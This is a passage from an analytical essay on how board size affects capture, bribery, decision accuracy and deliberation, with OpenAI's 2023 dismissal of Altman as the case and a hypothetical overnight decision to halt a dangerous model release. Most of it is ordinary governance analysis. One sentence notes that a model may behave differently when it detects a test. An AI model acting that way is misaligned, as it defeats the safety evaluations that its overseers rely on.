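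The new board had reason to favor this account, since it had already accepted Altman's return. But Sutskever, who had helped dismiss him, also testified that the process was rushed, and he attributed this to the directors' inexperience with boards.

The directors also failed to secure the support of the successor they chose for Altman. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she did not seem to understand that her own support would legitimize it. The four directors could have settled this with her before November 17 as easily as a board of eleven could have.

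The four directors had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have quashed the discussions, an open inquiry might have ended with the critics losing their seats. The bylaws allowed either side to remove the other without warning, which gave the advantage to whichever side gathered four signatures first. A rule requiring notice and a hearing before members could expel a director would have reduced the pressure to act first, without adding any seats.

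Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees all together best explains why Altman's dismissal did not last. INSEAD Knowledge points out that the offer gave the company's highly paid experts unusual power. It would have been just as attractive if a larger board had dismissed Altman. Fewer employees might have wanted to accept it if the directors had prepared better, especially if they had told employees that senior executives shared the board's concerns. Directors who were willing to see the company fail could have held out, but few boards of any size would do that.

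### What a board of eleven would probably have changed

Assuming Altman and Brockman voted no, the four directors would have needed support from two of the five additional directors on a board of eleven, or one of the three on the earlier board of nine. The table shows how often they would have succeeded if each additional director had the same chance of supporting them and decided independently.

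| Chance that each additional director votes to dismiss | Dismissal passes on a board of nine | Dismissal passes on a board of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 8% |
| 30% | 66% | 47% |
| 50% | 88% | 81% |

These figures are only illustrative, since real directors influence one another. But they suggest that the additional directors' views would have mattered more than whether the board had nine seats or eleven. The vote to dismiss Altman would almost certainly have failed if he had helped choose five loyal directors, and would probably have passed if the five had been as worried as McCauley and Toner.

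A board of eleven would have made secrecy harder. The four would have had to approach at least two more directors to get a majority, and anyone they approached could have alerted Altman or insisted on hearing his side. That might have led to the inquiry that WilmerHale found missing, but it might also have given Altman time to collect six signatures and remove his critics.

A larger board would have made the decision harder to reverse only if the decision had started with broad support. Suppose eleven directors had voted six to five for dismissal, and the majority had then removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Nine directors would remain, split six to three. If Sutskever and one other director had then changed sides, there would have been a five-to-four majority for bringing Altman back. On the actual board, all four remaining directors had supported the dismissal, so three had to give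 way before there was a majority against it.

A decision backed by eight or nine of eleven directors would have been much more durable, and employees might have found it harder to see it as the work of a small faction. To win that many votes, the directors who wanted to remove Altman would probably have needed firsthand evidence, a committed successor and an explanation they could give in public. A board of eleven would therefore probably have acted later and prepared better, or not acted at all. If the four were right that they could not trust what Altman told them, inaction would have left the board relying on him for information about the company's most dangerous products.

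## How a board is captured, and when more seats prevent it

To capture a board, someone must reliably control enough directors to win its votes. Adding seats makes this much harder if they have to win directors over one at a time, but helps far less if a single appointment, briefing or threat can sway many directors at once.

### Winning over directors one at a time

Suppose each director has the same probability p of falling under one person's control, and that losing one director makes it no more likely that the others will follow. On a board of n directors, where m votes are a majority, the probability that this person controls a majority is

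P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directors out of n, so each term is the probability of capturing exactly k of them. On a board of three with p = 0.2, the chance of capturing exactly two directors is 9.6% and of capturing all three is 0.8%, for a total risk of 10.4%.

| Seats | Risk at p = 0.1 | Risk at p = 0.2 | Risk at p = 0.4 | Risk at p = 0.6 |
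|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 21.3% | 78.7% |

Adding seats protects a board most when each director is already hard to capture. If p, the chance that any given director is captured, is 0.2, going from three seats to fifteen cuts the risk of a captured majority by a factor of about 25. At p = 0.4, the same change cuts the risk by less than half. Above p = 0.5, extra seats increase the risk, because the captured share of a larger board tends to be closer to p, which is then a majority.

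A captor who only wants to stop the board from acting, such as a chief executive trying to avoid dismissal, may need fewer directors. If each director on a board of six independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing the four needed to carry a decision is 1.7%, but the chance of capturing the three needed to block one is 9.9%. On a board of seven, carrying and blocking a decision each take four directors, so the chance is 3.3% for both.

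### Choosing the directors

The calculation changes if the same person or body fills every seat. Suppose someone captures the appointer with probability r, and every director then follows the appointer's wishes. If the appointer remains independent, a would-be captor still has to win directors over separately. The total risk is r + (1 − r) × P(n, p).

With r = 10% and p = 20%, the risk is 19.4% for three seats, 15.2% for five, 11.8% for nine and 10.4% for fifteen. Adding seats cannot bring it below 10%. Halving r to 5% would reduce the risk on a board of nine from 11.8% to 6.9%, a much larger reduction than adding six directors would achieve.

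Adding seats helps prevent capture if independent appointers fill them. Suppose a captor controls four of nine directors through their appointer, and each of the other five independently has a 20% chance of giving way. The captor needs only one of those five for a majority and has a 67% chance of getting at least one. If independent appointers add six directors who are equally likely to give way, the captor needs four of eleven, and the chance falls to 16%. But if the captured appointer fills the new seats, the captor has ten of fifteen votes, already a majority.

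A chief executive rarely has a formal right to appoint directors, but often has a say in who joins. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured this influence at large, medium and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010, using the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. These "co-opted" directors made up 47% of the board on average. Companies with a larger co-opted share paid their chief executives more, without tying pay more closely to performance, and invested more. Coles, Daniel and Naveen interpret these results as a sign that the boards were monitoring less closely.

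Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive showed the same pattern. Those who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived seemed to be the effective monitors, but they made up only about 35% of the average board. A joining date is a crude measure of loyalty, since directors sometimes choose a colleague the chief executive doesn't want. Still, it was a better predictor of how closely boards monitored the chief executive than the usual measure, the number of independent directors.

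Enlarging a weak board can therefore increase its share of co-opted directors. When US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors in the early 2000s, companies that fell short generally appointed new ones. Coles and colleagues count them all as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. If a nine-member board with four co-opted directors adds four more members under the same chief executive, the co-opted share rises from four of nine to eight of thirteen, a majority.

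A large board does not necessarily take longer than a small one to capture through appointments. If directors serve for ten years on average, about a tenth of the seats open each year, whether the board has five seats or fifteen. A chief executive who influences every appointment could have a friendly majority after roughly five years in either case.

### Why directors let a chief executive influence appointments

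Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain this influence as the result of bargaining. In their model, the company's early results give directors evidence of the chief executive's ability. The directors and the chief executive then bargain over the executive's pay and who will fill board vacancies. Afterwards, the directors decide whether to put effort into assessing the chief executive's ability more closely, and whether to keep or dismiss the executive. A more independent board is more willing to make this closer assessment.

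A chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming better than any likely successor. A chief executive with exceptional results is hard to replace, so the directors give way on appointments and the board becomes less independent. Poor results weaken the chief executive's position and lead to the appointment of more independent directors. This explanation does not depend on the number of seats. OpenAI's directors learned how much a lack of acceptable successors can weaken a board only after they had dismissed Altman in 2023.

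*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) tested the model on more than 87,000 annual records of US companies from 1918 to 2011. Within a given company, the independent share of the board fell by about 0.14 percentage points for each year a chief executive stayed. Over ten years, that is only 1.4 points, or about a seventh of one seat on a ten-member board. The decline was steeper after strong performance, as the model predicts. It disappeared after the reforms of the early 2000s, but long-serving chief executives then became more likely to also chair the board, which suggests that they were exerting their influence in another way.

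The small decline may understate the change in loyalties. Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. An old friend of the chief executive would pass that test, so a chief executive could replace sceptical outsiders with sympathetic ones without changing the figure.

Whether the bargain amounts to capture is also debatable. Directors who have good evidence that a chief executive is able may be right to spend less time checking. But the extra trust can outlast the reasons for it. When chief executives died or left because of serious illness, share prices rose about 3% more if the person had been powerful, meaning a founder, a board chair or someone with long tenure. Investors apparently thought some of these people had stayed too long. At an AI company, commercial success could give a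 chief executive this bargaining power even if the board's main concern is safety.

### Controlling what directors know

A chief executive can also influence directors without choosing them. The economist Michael Jensen pointed out in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993) that the chief executive almost always sets the board's agenda and decides what information it receives. This limits even talented directors. Because it affects all of them at once, in the model above it is more like a captured appointer than a series of separate captures.

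The chief executive has a reason to withhold information from the board. Fully briefed directors would give better advice, but they could also more easily tell bad luck from bad management.

Extra seats help only if the new directors have their own sources of information. If each director independently has a 10% chance of learning about a hidden problem, the chance that at least one finds out is 41% on a board of five and 79% on a board of fifteen. That director must still recognise it as a problem and persuade a majority. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, argue that a director is much more likely to monitor a subject well if they combine independence, expertise in that subject, enough time and attention, and motivation. A new director who lacks even one of these may add little scrutiny.

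Directors' access to staff can matter more than another seat. Jensen recommended that directors regularly meet executives below the chief executive. At OpenAI, much of the outside directors' evidence about Altman came from his senior executives.

### Pay, business ties and the price of a vote

Money can influence a board through the fees that all directors receive or through separate deals with some of them. Fees give every director a reason to keep their seat. Directors of an acquired company usually lose their seats, and *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) describes research by Harford on what this means for them financially. Outside directors gained too little on their shares, on average, to make up for the lost fees, so they had a financial reason to resist even offers that were good for stockholders. Adding seats at the same fee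 does not remove that reason.

Separate deals, such as a consulting contract or an order from a director's own company, seem easier to deter by adding directors. In Hermalin and Weisbach's simple version of the argument, directors could steal $10 million and share it equally, each would face a penalty worth $1 million, and any one of them could stop the theft at no cost. With nine directors, each would get about $1.1 million and come out ahead, but with eleven, each would get about $0.9 million and lose out. Their survey also cites Meissner's study of early nineteenth-century New England banks, in which he argued that a director who wanted a bad loan would eventually have to pay colleagues more than the loan was worth.

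*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that this reasoning can fail, because an outsider who rewards decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at no cost. The working paper version (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates this with three neighbours who own a green space. A developer offers a very low price for it, and the sale needs two votes. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour $100,000 worse off. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive.

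Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two vote the same way, they settle the outcome between them, and a yes vote earns a cent. If they split, a yes vote causes a loss of $100,000 but brings in $100,000.01. So all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents for a decision that costs the neighbours $300,000.

The same offer works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. If a decision must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, so the briber has to compensate every member in full.

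The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The briber can see every vote and make each payment depend on all of them.
- Members care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote.
- Members can talk to one another but cannot make binding agreements.

The bribe also works only if no rival is bidding for the members' votes and the members believe the briber will pay. The neighbours can't protect themselves by promising each other to vote no, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

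Dropping the second assumption makes a large difference for company directors, who may feel guilty about a corrupt vote or suffer for it in court or in their careers. If each director would lose $100,000 from the decision and another $50,000 from having voted for it, the briber must pay at least $50,000 for each vote instead of a cent, even when no vote is decisive. Under Dal Bó's formula, the cheapest capture then costs about $150,000 on a board of three, $450,000 on a board of nine and $750,000 on a board of fifteen. So free capture is unlikely when directors expect to be held accountable for their votes, and extra seats make capture more expensive.

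Secret voting removes the first assumption, because the briber sees only the result. The briber then has to pay for the outcome, and must fully compensate the smallest group that can carry the vote. For the neighbours, this raises the price from almost nothing to $200,000. Bribing a board of fifteen would cost $800,000 if each member stood to lose $100,000.

But secrecy also hides votes from the people to whom members answer. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret voting unless individual accountability is strong and the people judging the votes are well informed. Suppose a bad decision would cost each of three members $100,000, and those blamed for it would also lose a post worth $50,000. Capturing the board costs $150,000 if votes are public and $300,000 if they are secret, because the public would then blame and replace all three members. If the post is worth $200,000 or more, secrecy no longer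 raises the cost of capture.

Votes on a company's board are hard to keep secret. The chief executive often sits on the board and can watch colleagues vote, and even a written ballot fails if a director loyal to the chief executive reports who argued for what. Dal Bó notes that when a briber has such a spy, public voting is better because it lets the people who hold members to account know as much as the briber does.

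Another defence is to let board members switch to a unanimity rule before they vote on the proposal. The briber can then no longer capture the board for free, though if the switch itself needs everyone's agreement, the briber only has to compensate one member for blocking it. The defence is strongest if any one member can demand unanimity, but that gives every member a veto.

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) found that capture could be cheap even without promises that depend on a decisive vote, which may seem too elaborate for a boardroom. In its model, each member privately knows how much the decision would hurt them, and the briber offers a payment for a yes vote. The briber wants to be certain of winning, even if members respond in the way that is worst for the briber.

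If three members' losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000, buying only the two votes needed would cost $200,000, because each payment has to cover the largest possible loss. Offering money to all three would cost only about $89,000 in total. The third offer makes each vote less likely to be decisive, so each member accepts less. The table applies the same formula to larger boards.

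| Seats | Cost of buying only the votes needed | Cost of making a smaller offer to every director |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 | $89,000 |
| 5 | $300,000 | $104,000 |
| 9 | $500,000 | $130,000 |
| 15 | $800,000 | $162,000 |

A board with five times as many directors costs less than twice as much to capture. Louis-Sidois and Musolff apply this to a chief executive who wants the board's support. If directors expect a proposal to pass however they vote, small favours may be enough to win their votes.

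### Friendship, loyalty and pressure

Friendships take time, so a chief executive might cultivate four directors but not twelve. The binomial model fits best here, and less well if directors recommend their own friends for vacancies or the whole board shares a habit of deference. Jensen blamed boards for valuing courtesy over frankness, and repeated a story about John Hanley, a retired head of the chemical company Monsanto. Before joining a company's board, Hanley asked to meet its lawyer and outside accountants. At the first board dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed confused about whether he was to be a director or the chief executive, a remark that would warn every director present, however large the board. Hanley quit after a year.

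Directors may also want a reputation for not causing trouble, which could help them get seats on other boards. A larger board does not change that incentive, and directors may find it easier to stay silent when more colleagues could speak up instead.

Threats are most effective against directors who work for the chief executive. Jensen thought it almost impossible for them to criticise their boss openly, and recommended that the chief executive be the only executive on the board. On this view, enlarging a board from seven to eleven by adding four senior managers would weaken it. Sutskever's vote against Altman shows that an executive can still oppose a chief executive, at least in secret.

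A threat to the whole company, like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023, puts the same pressure on every director, so adding seats does little to help the board resist it.

### Leaving seats empty

Someone who cannot choose new directors may still gain from delaying their appointment. Suppose a chief executive has three reliable allies on a board of nine and needs two more votes to pass or block a proposal. If three of the other six directors leave and nobody replaces them, the three allies can block any proposal by themselves and need only one more vote to pass one.

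A larger authorised board gives some protection against capture, because more people have to leave before control shifts. Vacancies can also help a chief executive's opponents, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. A deadline for filling vacancies would have protected both sides better than more authorised seats.

### The case that large boards are easier to control

Jensen held that boards of more than seven or eight people are less likely to work well and are "easier for the CEO to control". He cited research on groups, which found that beyond a certain size the trouble of coordinating people outweighs what extra members contribute. This research supports his claim about effectiveness more directly than his claim about control. Presumably, a chief executive who already runs the company can control a large board without a majority of committed allies, as long as the other directors never organise.

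Jensen also admired companies that investors had bought largely with borrowed money, whose boards typically shrank to seven or eight people. But directors on those boards held about 60% of the shares on average, which gave them a strong reason to watch management whatever the board's size. In their survey, Hermalin and Weisbach report that chief executives earn more at companies with larger boards, which fits Jensen's view. They suspect, however, that independence is the real cause of good monitoring, and that independent directors tend to prefer smaller boards.

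In theory, a larger board could do more monitoring than a smaller one, or less. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) points out that total effort may rise as a board grows even if each director does less. In the paper's example, the total depends on how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. Under one plausible assumption, a board four times as large does twice as much monitoring in total, and under another it does a quarter as much.

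In the binomial model, Jensen's argument is that p rises with the number of seats. A board of nine with p = 20% has a 2.0% risk of capture. If directors on a board of fifteen are slightly less careful, so that p is 25%, the larger board is still a little safer, at 1.7%. If p reaches 30%, its risk is 5.0%, so the extra seats make capture more likely.

Jensen's argument concerns a chief executive who benefits from passive directors, and Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model concerns one whose success brings influence over who joins the board. The binomial model concerns someone who has to win directors over separately, while Dal Bó's applies to a briber who can exploit each director's belief that one vote will not matter. A company worried that an investor might recruit its directors one by one has good reason to add seats, provided the investor has no say in filling them. If the danger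 is its own chief executive, the company should first remove that person's control over appointments and the board's information, because otherwise the new seats may go to the chief executive's allies.

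## What extra directors add to a decision, and why large boards stall

A board that nobody has captured can still make mistakes. Extra directors make it more likely that those with good judgement will outvote those who are wrong, but they also leave each director less time to speak and less reason to prepare.

### How a majority corrects individual mistakes

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed when adding voters makes a group more likely to decide correctly. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters make mistakes independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (comparing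 groups with odd numbers), and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is wrong more often than right, a larger group does worse.

The calculation is the same as in the binomial model of capture, but p is now the chance that a director votes correctly. If p is 60%, a board of five has a 34.6% chance that exactly three directors are right, a 25.9% chance that exactly four are, and a 7.8% chance that all five are, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. This rises to 73% with nine directors and 79% with fifteen. Going from one director to five raises accuracy by eight percentage points, while going from nine to fifteen raises it by only five.

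Directors on the same board seldom make mistakes independently, because they read the same papers, hear the same presentation and often come from similar careers. A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because a document that misleads two directors will lead them to the same mistake even if they never influence each other.

The table shows how much this can matter. In every column, each director is right 60% of the time. In the third column, all the directors rely on one briefing. When the briefing is sound, which is 70% of the time, each director has a 75% chance of voting correctly. When it is misleading, the chance falls to 25%. The last column is a simple case of another model in the encyclopedia, in which voters copy an opinion leader. Each director copies the chair's vote half the time and otherwise decides alone.

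| Seats | Majority right if directors err independently | Majority right if all use one briefing | Majority right if directors copy the chair half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| 9 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| 15 | 79% | 69% | 61% |

When directors share a briefing, expanding the board from five to fifteen raises accuracy by about three percentage points instead of ten. Even a board of a thousand could not exceed 70% accuracy, because the briefing is sound only 70% of the time. If directors copy the chair, adding more of them does not improve accuracy.

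A new director helps most by bringing evidence the others lack. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. An AI company's director can add evidence in a similar way by questioning the engineers or asking an outside laboratory to test the model. Even separate tests can share a flaw, for instance if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

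The theorem also assumes that new voters are as able as the old ones. If three directors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding two directors who are right only 55% of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to about 85%. A board that has already appointed the best people it can find may lose accuracy by growing.

Some board decisions lack the kind of correct answer the theorem requires. Whether a model can find unknown security flaws is a question of fact, though the available tests may not settle it. But how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits is partly a question of values. More directors may bring more views on that question, but the theorem cannot show that a larger board's majority is more likely to be right.

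### Discussion, expertise and committee work

Besides voting, directors can tell one another what they know, which makes their opinions more alike but usually better informed. Discussion is most useful when members start with different information and ways of thinking. But it can do harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if members pass on misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader.

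Extra directors can also add expertise. Deciding whether to release a frontier model may require knowledge of cybersecurity, biology, law and the company's finances, and a board of three probably lacks a specialist in at least one of them. A single expert who notices an error can change every other director's vote. Condorcet's calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts the expert's vote the same as anyone else's.

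A board also needs enough people for its committees. Listed companies commonly have separate committees for audit, executive pay and nominations, and an AI company may add one for safety. If each committee has three members, all independent directors, there are twelve places to fill. Six independent directors could fill them by serving on two committees each. If the board had only three, they would all have to sit on all four committees, and the same three people would make every committee's decisions.

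### Why large boards stall

In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992), the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton and the Harvard Business School professor Jay Lorsch proposed a limit on board size. They thought the most common problem for directors was lack of time. The typical US board met fewer than eight times a year, rarely for a full working day, and management's reports and formalities took up too much of that time. They argued that with more than ten members, it becomes harder for everyone to express an opinion in the time that remains.

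Suppose a meeting lasts four hours and presentations take half of it. Each director on a board of five then has 24 minutes to speak, compared with about 13 on a board of nine and eight on a board of fifteen. In eight minutes a director can state a view but has little time to ask a question, hear management's answer and challenge it.

The number of relationships on a board grows faster than the number of seats. Among n directors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a board of five has 10, a board of nine has 36 and a board of fifteen has 105. *Group Dynamics and Behavior*, a textbook chapter, explains that members of a larger group have less time for each relationship and form weaker bonds. Weaker bonds matter most in a crisis, when directors may have to decide quickly whether to believe a colleague's account of something they haven't seen.

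Lipton and Lorsch also blamed the unwritten rules of most boardrooms, which discouraged directors from speaking out, especially to criticise management. They argued that the shortage of time on a large board strengthened the expectation that directors would keep quiet. Michael Jensen criticised boardroom courtesy on similar grounds a year later. If every director privately doubts the chief executive but waits for someone else to say so, a board can stall even though a majority would vote for change.

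Lipton and Lorsch therefore proposed a maximum of ten directors and preferred eight or nine, when the average board in one survey had twelve. They expected a board of this size to let members get to know one another, contribute to discussions and reach a genuine consensus. They also wanted at least two independent directors for every director with a connection to the company. They argued that five or six carefully chosen independent directors could provide enough viewpoints, in response to the objection that a board of this size would have too few.

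They argue mainly from their experience of boards. Their argument explains why discussion becomes harder as a board grows, but not why the limit should be ten rather than eight or twelve. They accepted that some larger boards worked very well, and advised those companies to shrink their boards gradually as directors retired. Several of their other proposals would also reduce delay without removing any seats. They wanted boards to meet for a full day at least every two months, and directors to spend more than 100 hours a year on each board. If a board of fifteen doubled its discussion time, each director would have as long to speak as on a board of seven or eight that kept its discussion time the same.

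Larger boards can also be harder to schedule, depending on how many directors must attend. If each director has a 90% chance of being free at a given time, the chance that everyone can attend is 59% for a board of five and 21% for a board of fifteen. Requiring full attendance therefore means longer waits as a board grows, but a majority will almost always be available at either size.

### Why directors may prepare less

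A director who spends a weekend reading safety test results gives up their own time, while everyone gains from the better decision. On a larger board, that director's vote is also less likely to change the outcome. Each director therefore has more reason to free-ride by relying on the others' preparation.

Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, used this reasoning to challenge American judges who had called six-person juries inferior to juries of twelve. In the model, all jurors want a correct verdict, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each juror decides privately whether to follow the evidence closely, which takes a fixed amount of effort. Each juror who makes the effort gets an indication of guilt or innocence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority of these jurors decides the verdict. Because the effort is individual but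 everyone shares the benefit, a larger jury can be less accurate than a smaller one.

Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, reworked the model with numbers. In their example, an attentive juror's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the effort of paying attention is a tenth as large as the benefit each juror gets from a correct verdict. If nobody pays attention, the jury in effect tosses a coin.

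The first attentive juror raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%. A second adds nothing, because two jurors either agree or tie. A third raises it by about nine percentage points, a fifth by five and a ninth by only two. From the third onwards, a juror who is sure the others are attentive gains too little to justify the effort of being attentive too, which is set at ten points.

Jurors don't know how many others are paying attention, so in the model each pays attention with some probability. Under Bag and colleagues' formulas, a single juror always pays attention and is right 75% of the time. On a jury of three, each juror pays attention 42% of the time, and the jury is right about 71% of the time. On a jury of twelve, those figures fall to 10% and about 69%. The nine extra jurors add no accuracy because the expected number of attentive jurors stays slightly above one.

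But the loss from having too many jurors is small, at two percentage points between three and twelve. By comparison, going from three seats to fifteen cut the risk of capture by ten points when each director had a 20% chance of giving way. A company that fears someone will win over its directors one at a time might accept slightly less careful directors in return for that lower risk.

Bag and colleagues also found that the loss can disappear if jurors divide the work unequally. Some never pay attention and the rest behave like a smaller jury, so adding inattentive members no longer reduces accuracy. A chair could deliberately create a similar arrangement by making two or three named directors responsible for studying each question. This only works if those directors do the reading and the others know whom to trust.

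Unlike these jurors, real directors can lose their reputations or their seats if they don't prepare, and Delaware law requires them to inform themselves before they decide. These pressures may be weak, since a director who has skimmed the papers can look much like one who has studied them. But they make it unlikely that nine out of ten directors would ignore an important question, as jurors do in the model's jury of twelve.

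### What the models imply about the best size

If a company counts the cost of directors' time as well as the quality of their decisions, the best board size is smaller still. In Bag and colleagues' example, a single juror gives the greatest benefit after costs. The model leaves out capture and differences in expertise, so few people would conclude from it that a company should have one director.

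Paying members to gather information changes the result. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) studies a population that appoints a committee to investigate a question, pays its members and lets the majority decide. The aim is first to maximise the chance of a correct choice, and then to minimise the cost of investigation. The best committee is small if members can learn the answer fully, and small compared with the population if they can learn it only in part. In both cases, it should have more than one member.

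*Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* models a committee that hears from an expert with interests of their own, much as a board hears from its chief executive. It finds that a committee of more than five is never strictly better for society than a smaller one. The expert's information makes each additional member less useful. If the expert's bias is small enough that expert and member will probably want the same outcome, one member is enough. The result concerns how well a committee uses information, and a company could still want more than five directors to cover more subjects or to make the board harder to capture.

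The voting rule also affects how much directors learn. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models identical committee members who vote after collecting information that takes effort to gather. They gather less than would be best for the group, so a good voting rule has to encourage them to learn more as well as combine what they know. Requiring a large majority to change the existing position can be best only if each member can obtain sufficiently accurate information.

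That result is relevant to the two-thirds vote that OpenAI Group reportedly requires to dismiss its chief executive. If nonemployee directors can learn little about the chief executive's conduct, Persico's model does not support such a high threshold. A company might still choose it for another reason, such as protecting the chief executive from a sudden revolt. The same reasoning applies to a rule that requires a large majority to stop an AI model's release, when the evidence about its dangers is poor.

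### Do larger groups take longer to decide?

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, shared the common belief that committees are slow. He and John Morgan tested it in *Are two heads better than one?* (2005) by having Princeton students make the same kind of decision alone and in groups of five.

In one experiment, students drew balls from an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point within the first ten draws, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to work out which. They earned points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw after the change. Groups averaged 86.8 points out of 100 and individuals 83.7. Groups took 6.6 draws after the change before answering and individuals took 6.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

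In the other experiment, students ran the central bank of a simulated economy. They set interest rates for twenty quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At a random time, there was a lasting change in demand, which they had to recognise amid smaller, temporary disturbances. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups also reacted slightly sooner, though again the difference could have been due to chance.

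Requiring unanimity didn't slow the groups down either, because once three or four of the five students agreed, the others almost always joined them at once. But this might also have silenced a student who was right.

Blinder and Morgan then compared groups of four and eight in *Leadership in Groups* (2008). They recruited 252 students at Berkeley for 42 sessions of the central-bank game. Each student played twelve rounds alone, twelve in a group and twelve more alone. In about half of the sessions, the student with the best score from the first rounds led the group. The leader reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points.

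Groups again outscored individuals, 86.6 points to 81.1, and both waited about 3.3 quarters before changing the interest rate. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points higher than groups of four. After Blinder and Morgan allowed for the students' ability, that gap shrank to 1.3 points, and the evidence for it was weak. When they also allowed for the skill of each group's best player, which is likely to be higher in a larger group, the gap was about one point and could have been due to chance.

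The larger groups changed the interest rate less often, by about 0.27 changes per game against an average of 2.25. They were no slower to respond and no more likely to move the rate in the right direction. The game deducted points for each change, so their restraint helped their score. On a board, the same restraint could prevent a hasty dismissal or delay a necessary one.

In Blinder and Morgan's study, groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. Lipton and Lorsch recommended a lead director to speak for the independent directors and help them act promptly in a crisis, and this result is mild evidence against expecting much from one. But Blinder and Morgan chose their leaders for skill at the game, gave them little authority and watched them for only 90 minutes. That role differs from the job of an experienced director who can call colleagues together when the chief executive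 has failed.

The experiments count against the idea that groups always need more evidence before they act. They are less informative about a board that has hours to decide, because Blinder and Morgan measured time by how much new data a group saw, not in minutes or hours. The two researchers did not record how long decisions took in the first experiments, though they were quite certain that groups took longer. The students were also together in one room, shared a single goal and did not have to worry about offending a boss. The largest group had eight members, so the results cannot show whether a board of fifteen would stall.

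### Leaving the decision to a committee

Large boards usually deal with these problems by delegating work to committees, where a few directors can meet more often, learn a subject properly and speak at length. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does this for model releases.

Delegating a decision to a committee can improve it if the committee's members know more than the other directors. Suppose the directors on a board of fifteen are each right 60% of the time, err independently, and decide by majority vote. The full board would be right 79% of the time, but a committee of three such directors would be right only 65% of the time. If the three were specialists who were each right 75% of the time, the committee would be right 84% of the time.

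But a very small group is again making the decision, and it is as easy to capture as a board of three. Someone who wants to influence model releases needs to win over only two directors rather than eight of the fifteen.

The other twelve directors may be a weak check on the committee because, according to the free-rider models, they will prepare less once they know that specialists are handling the question. When the committee reports back, they may lack the knowledge or time to disagree. They need some direct source of evidence, such as a written opinion from any dissenting committee member or a yearly meeting with the company's safety staff without the chief executive present.

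A company can also limit what the committee may do alone. Someone trying to capture the committee would gain less if it could only pause a release for three days than if it could approve one. But a captured committee could still refuse to pause a release, so the full board should keep its own power to stop one, and directors outside the committee should be able to call a board meeting.

### An overnight decision to halt a release

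Suppose a test at six in the evening suggests that a new model can attack well-protected computer systems without help. The company plans to release the model at nine the next morning. Its safety staff think the result is probably real, but they need two more days to confirm it.

A large board may gather a quorum more easily than a small one. If each director independently has an 80% chance of joining a call at short notice, a majority will be available 94% of the time on a board of five and more than 99% of the time on a board of fifteen. If the chance is only 40%, the smaller board does better, with a majority available 32% of the time compared with 21%. At 80%, a committee of three will have at least two members available only 90% of the time. Handing an urgent decision to a committee can therefore make it harder to reach enough people, unless the board has named stand-ins or put committee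 members on call.

Written consent would be a poor substitute for a meeting because every director must sign. If each director were independently reachable 80% of the time, all members of a five-person board would be reachable 33% of the time, and all members of a fifteen-person board less than 4% of the time.

Once the directors are on the call, a board's size becomes more of a problem. If they have two hours and the staff need thirty minutes to explain the test, five directors would have 18 minutes each and fifteen would have six. Most of the fifteen would have to trust the few who understood the evidence. A board that large might well ask for more information and agree to meet again, even though the release was only hours away.

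When a board can't decide, as when its vote is tied, the release goes ahead if managers may proceed unless the board objects, and is postponed if they need its approval. Requiring approval makes stalling much less dangerous on a board of any size, though it delays some models that were safe. Frequent delays could do considerable harm to a company with competitors close behind, but waiting two days to finish a test is usually much less harmful than releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

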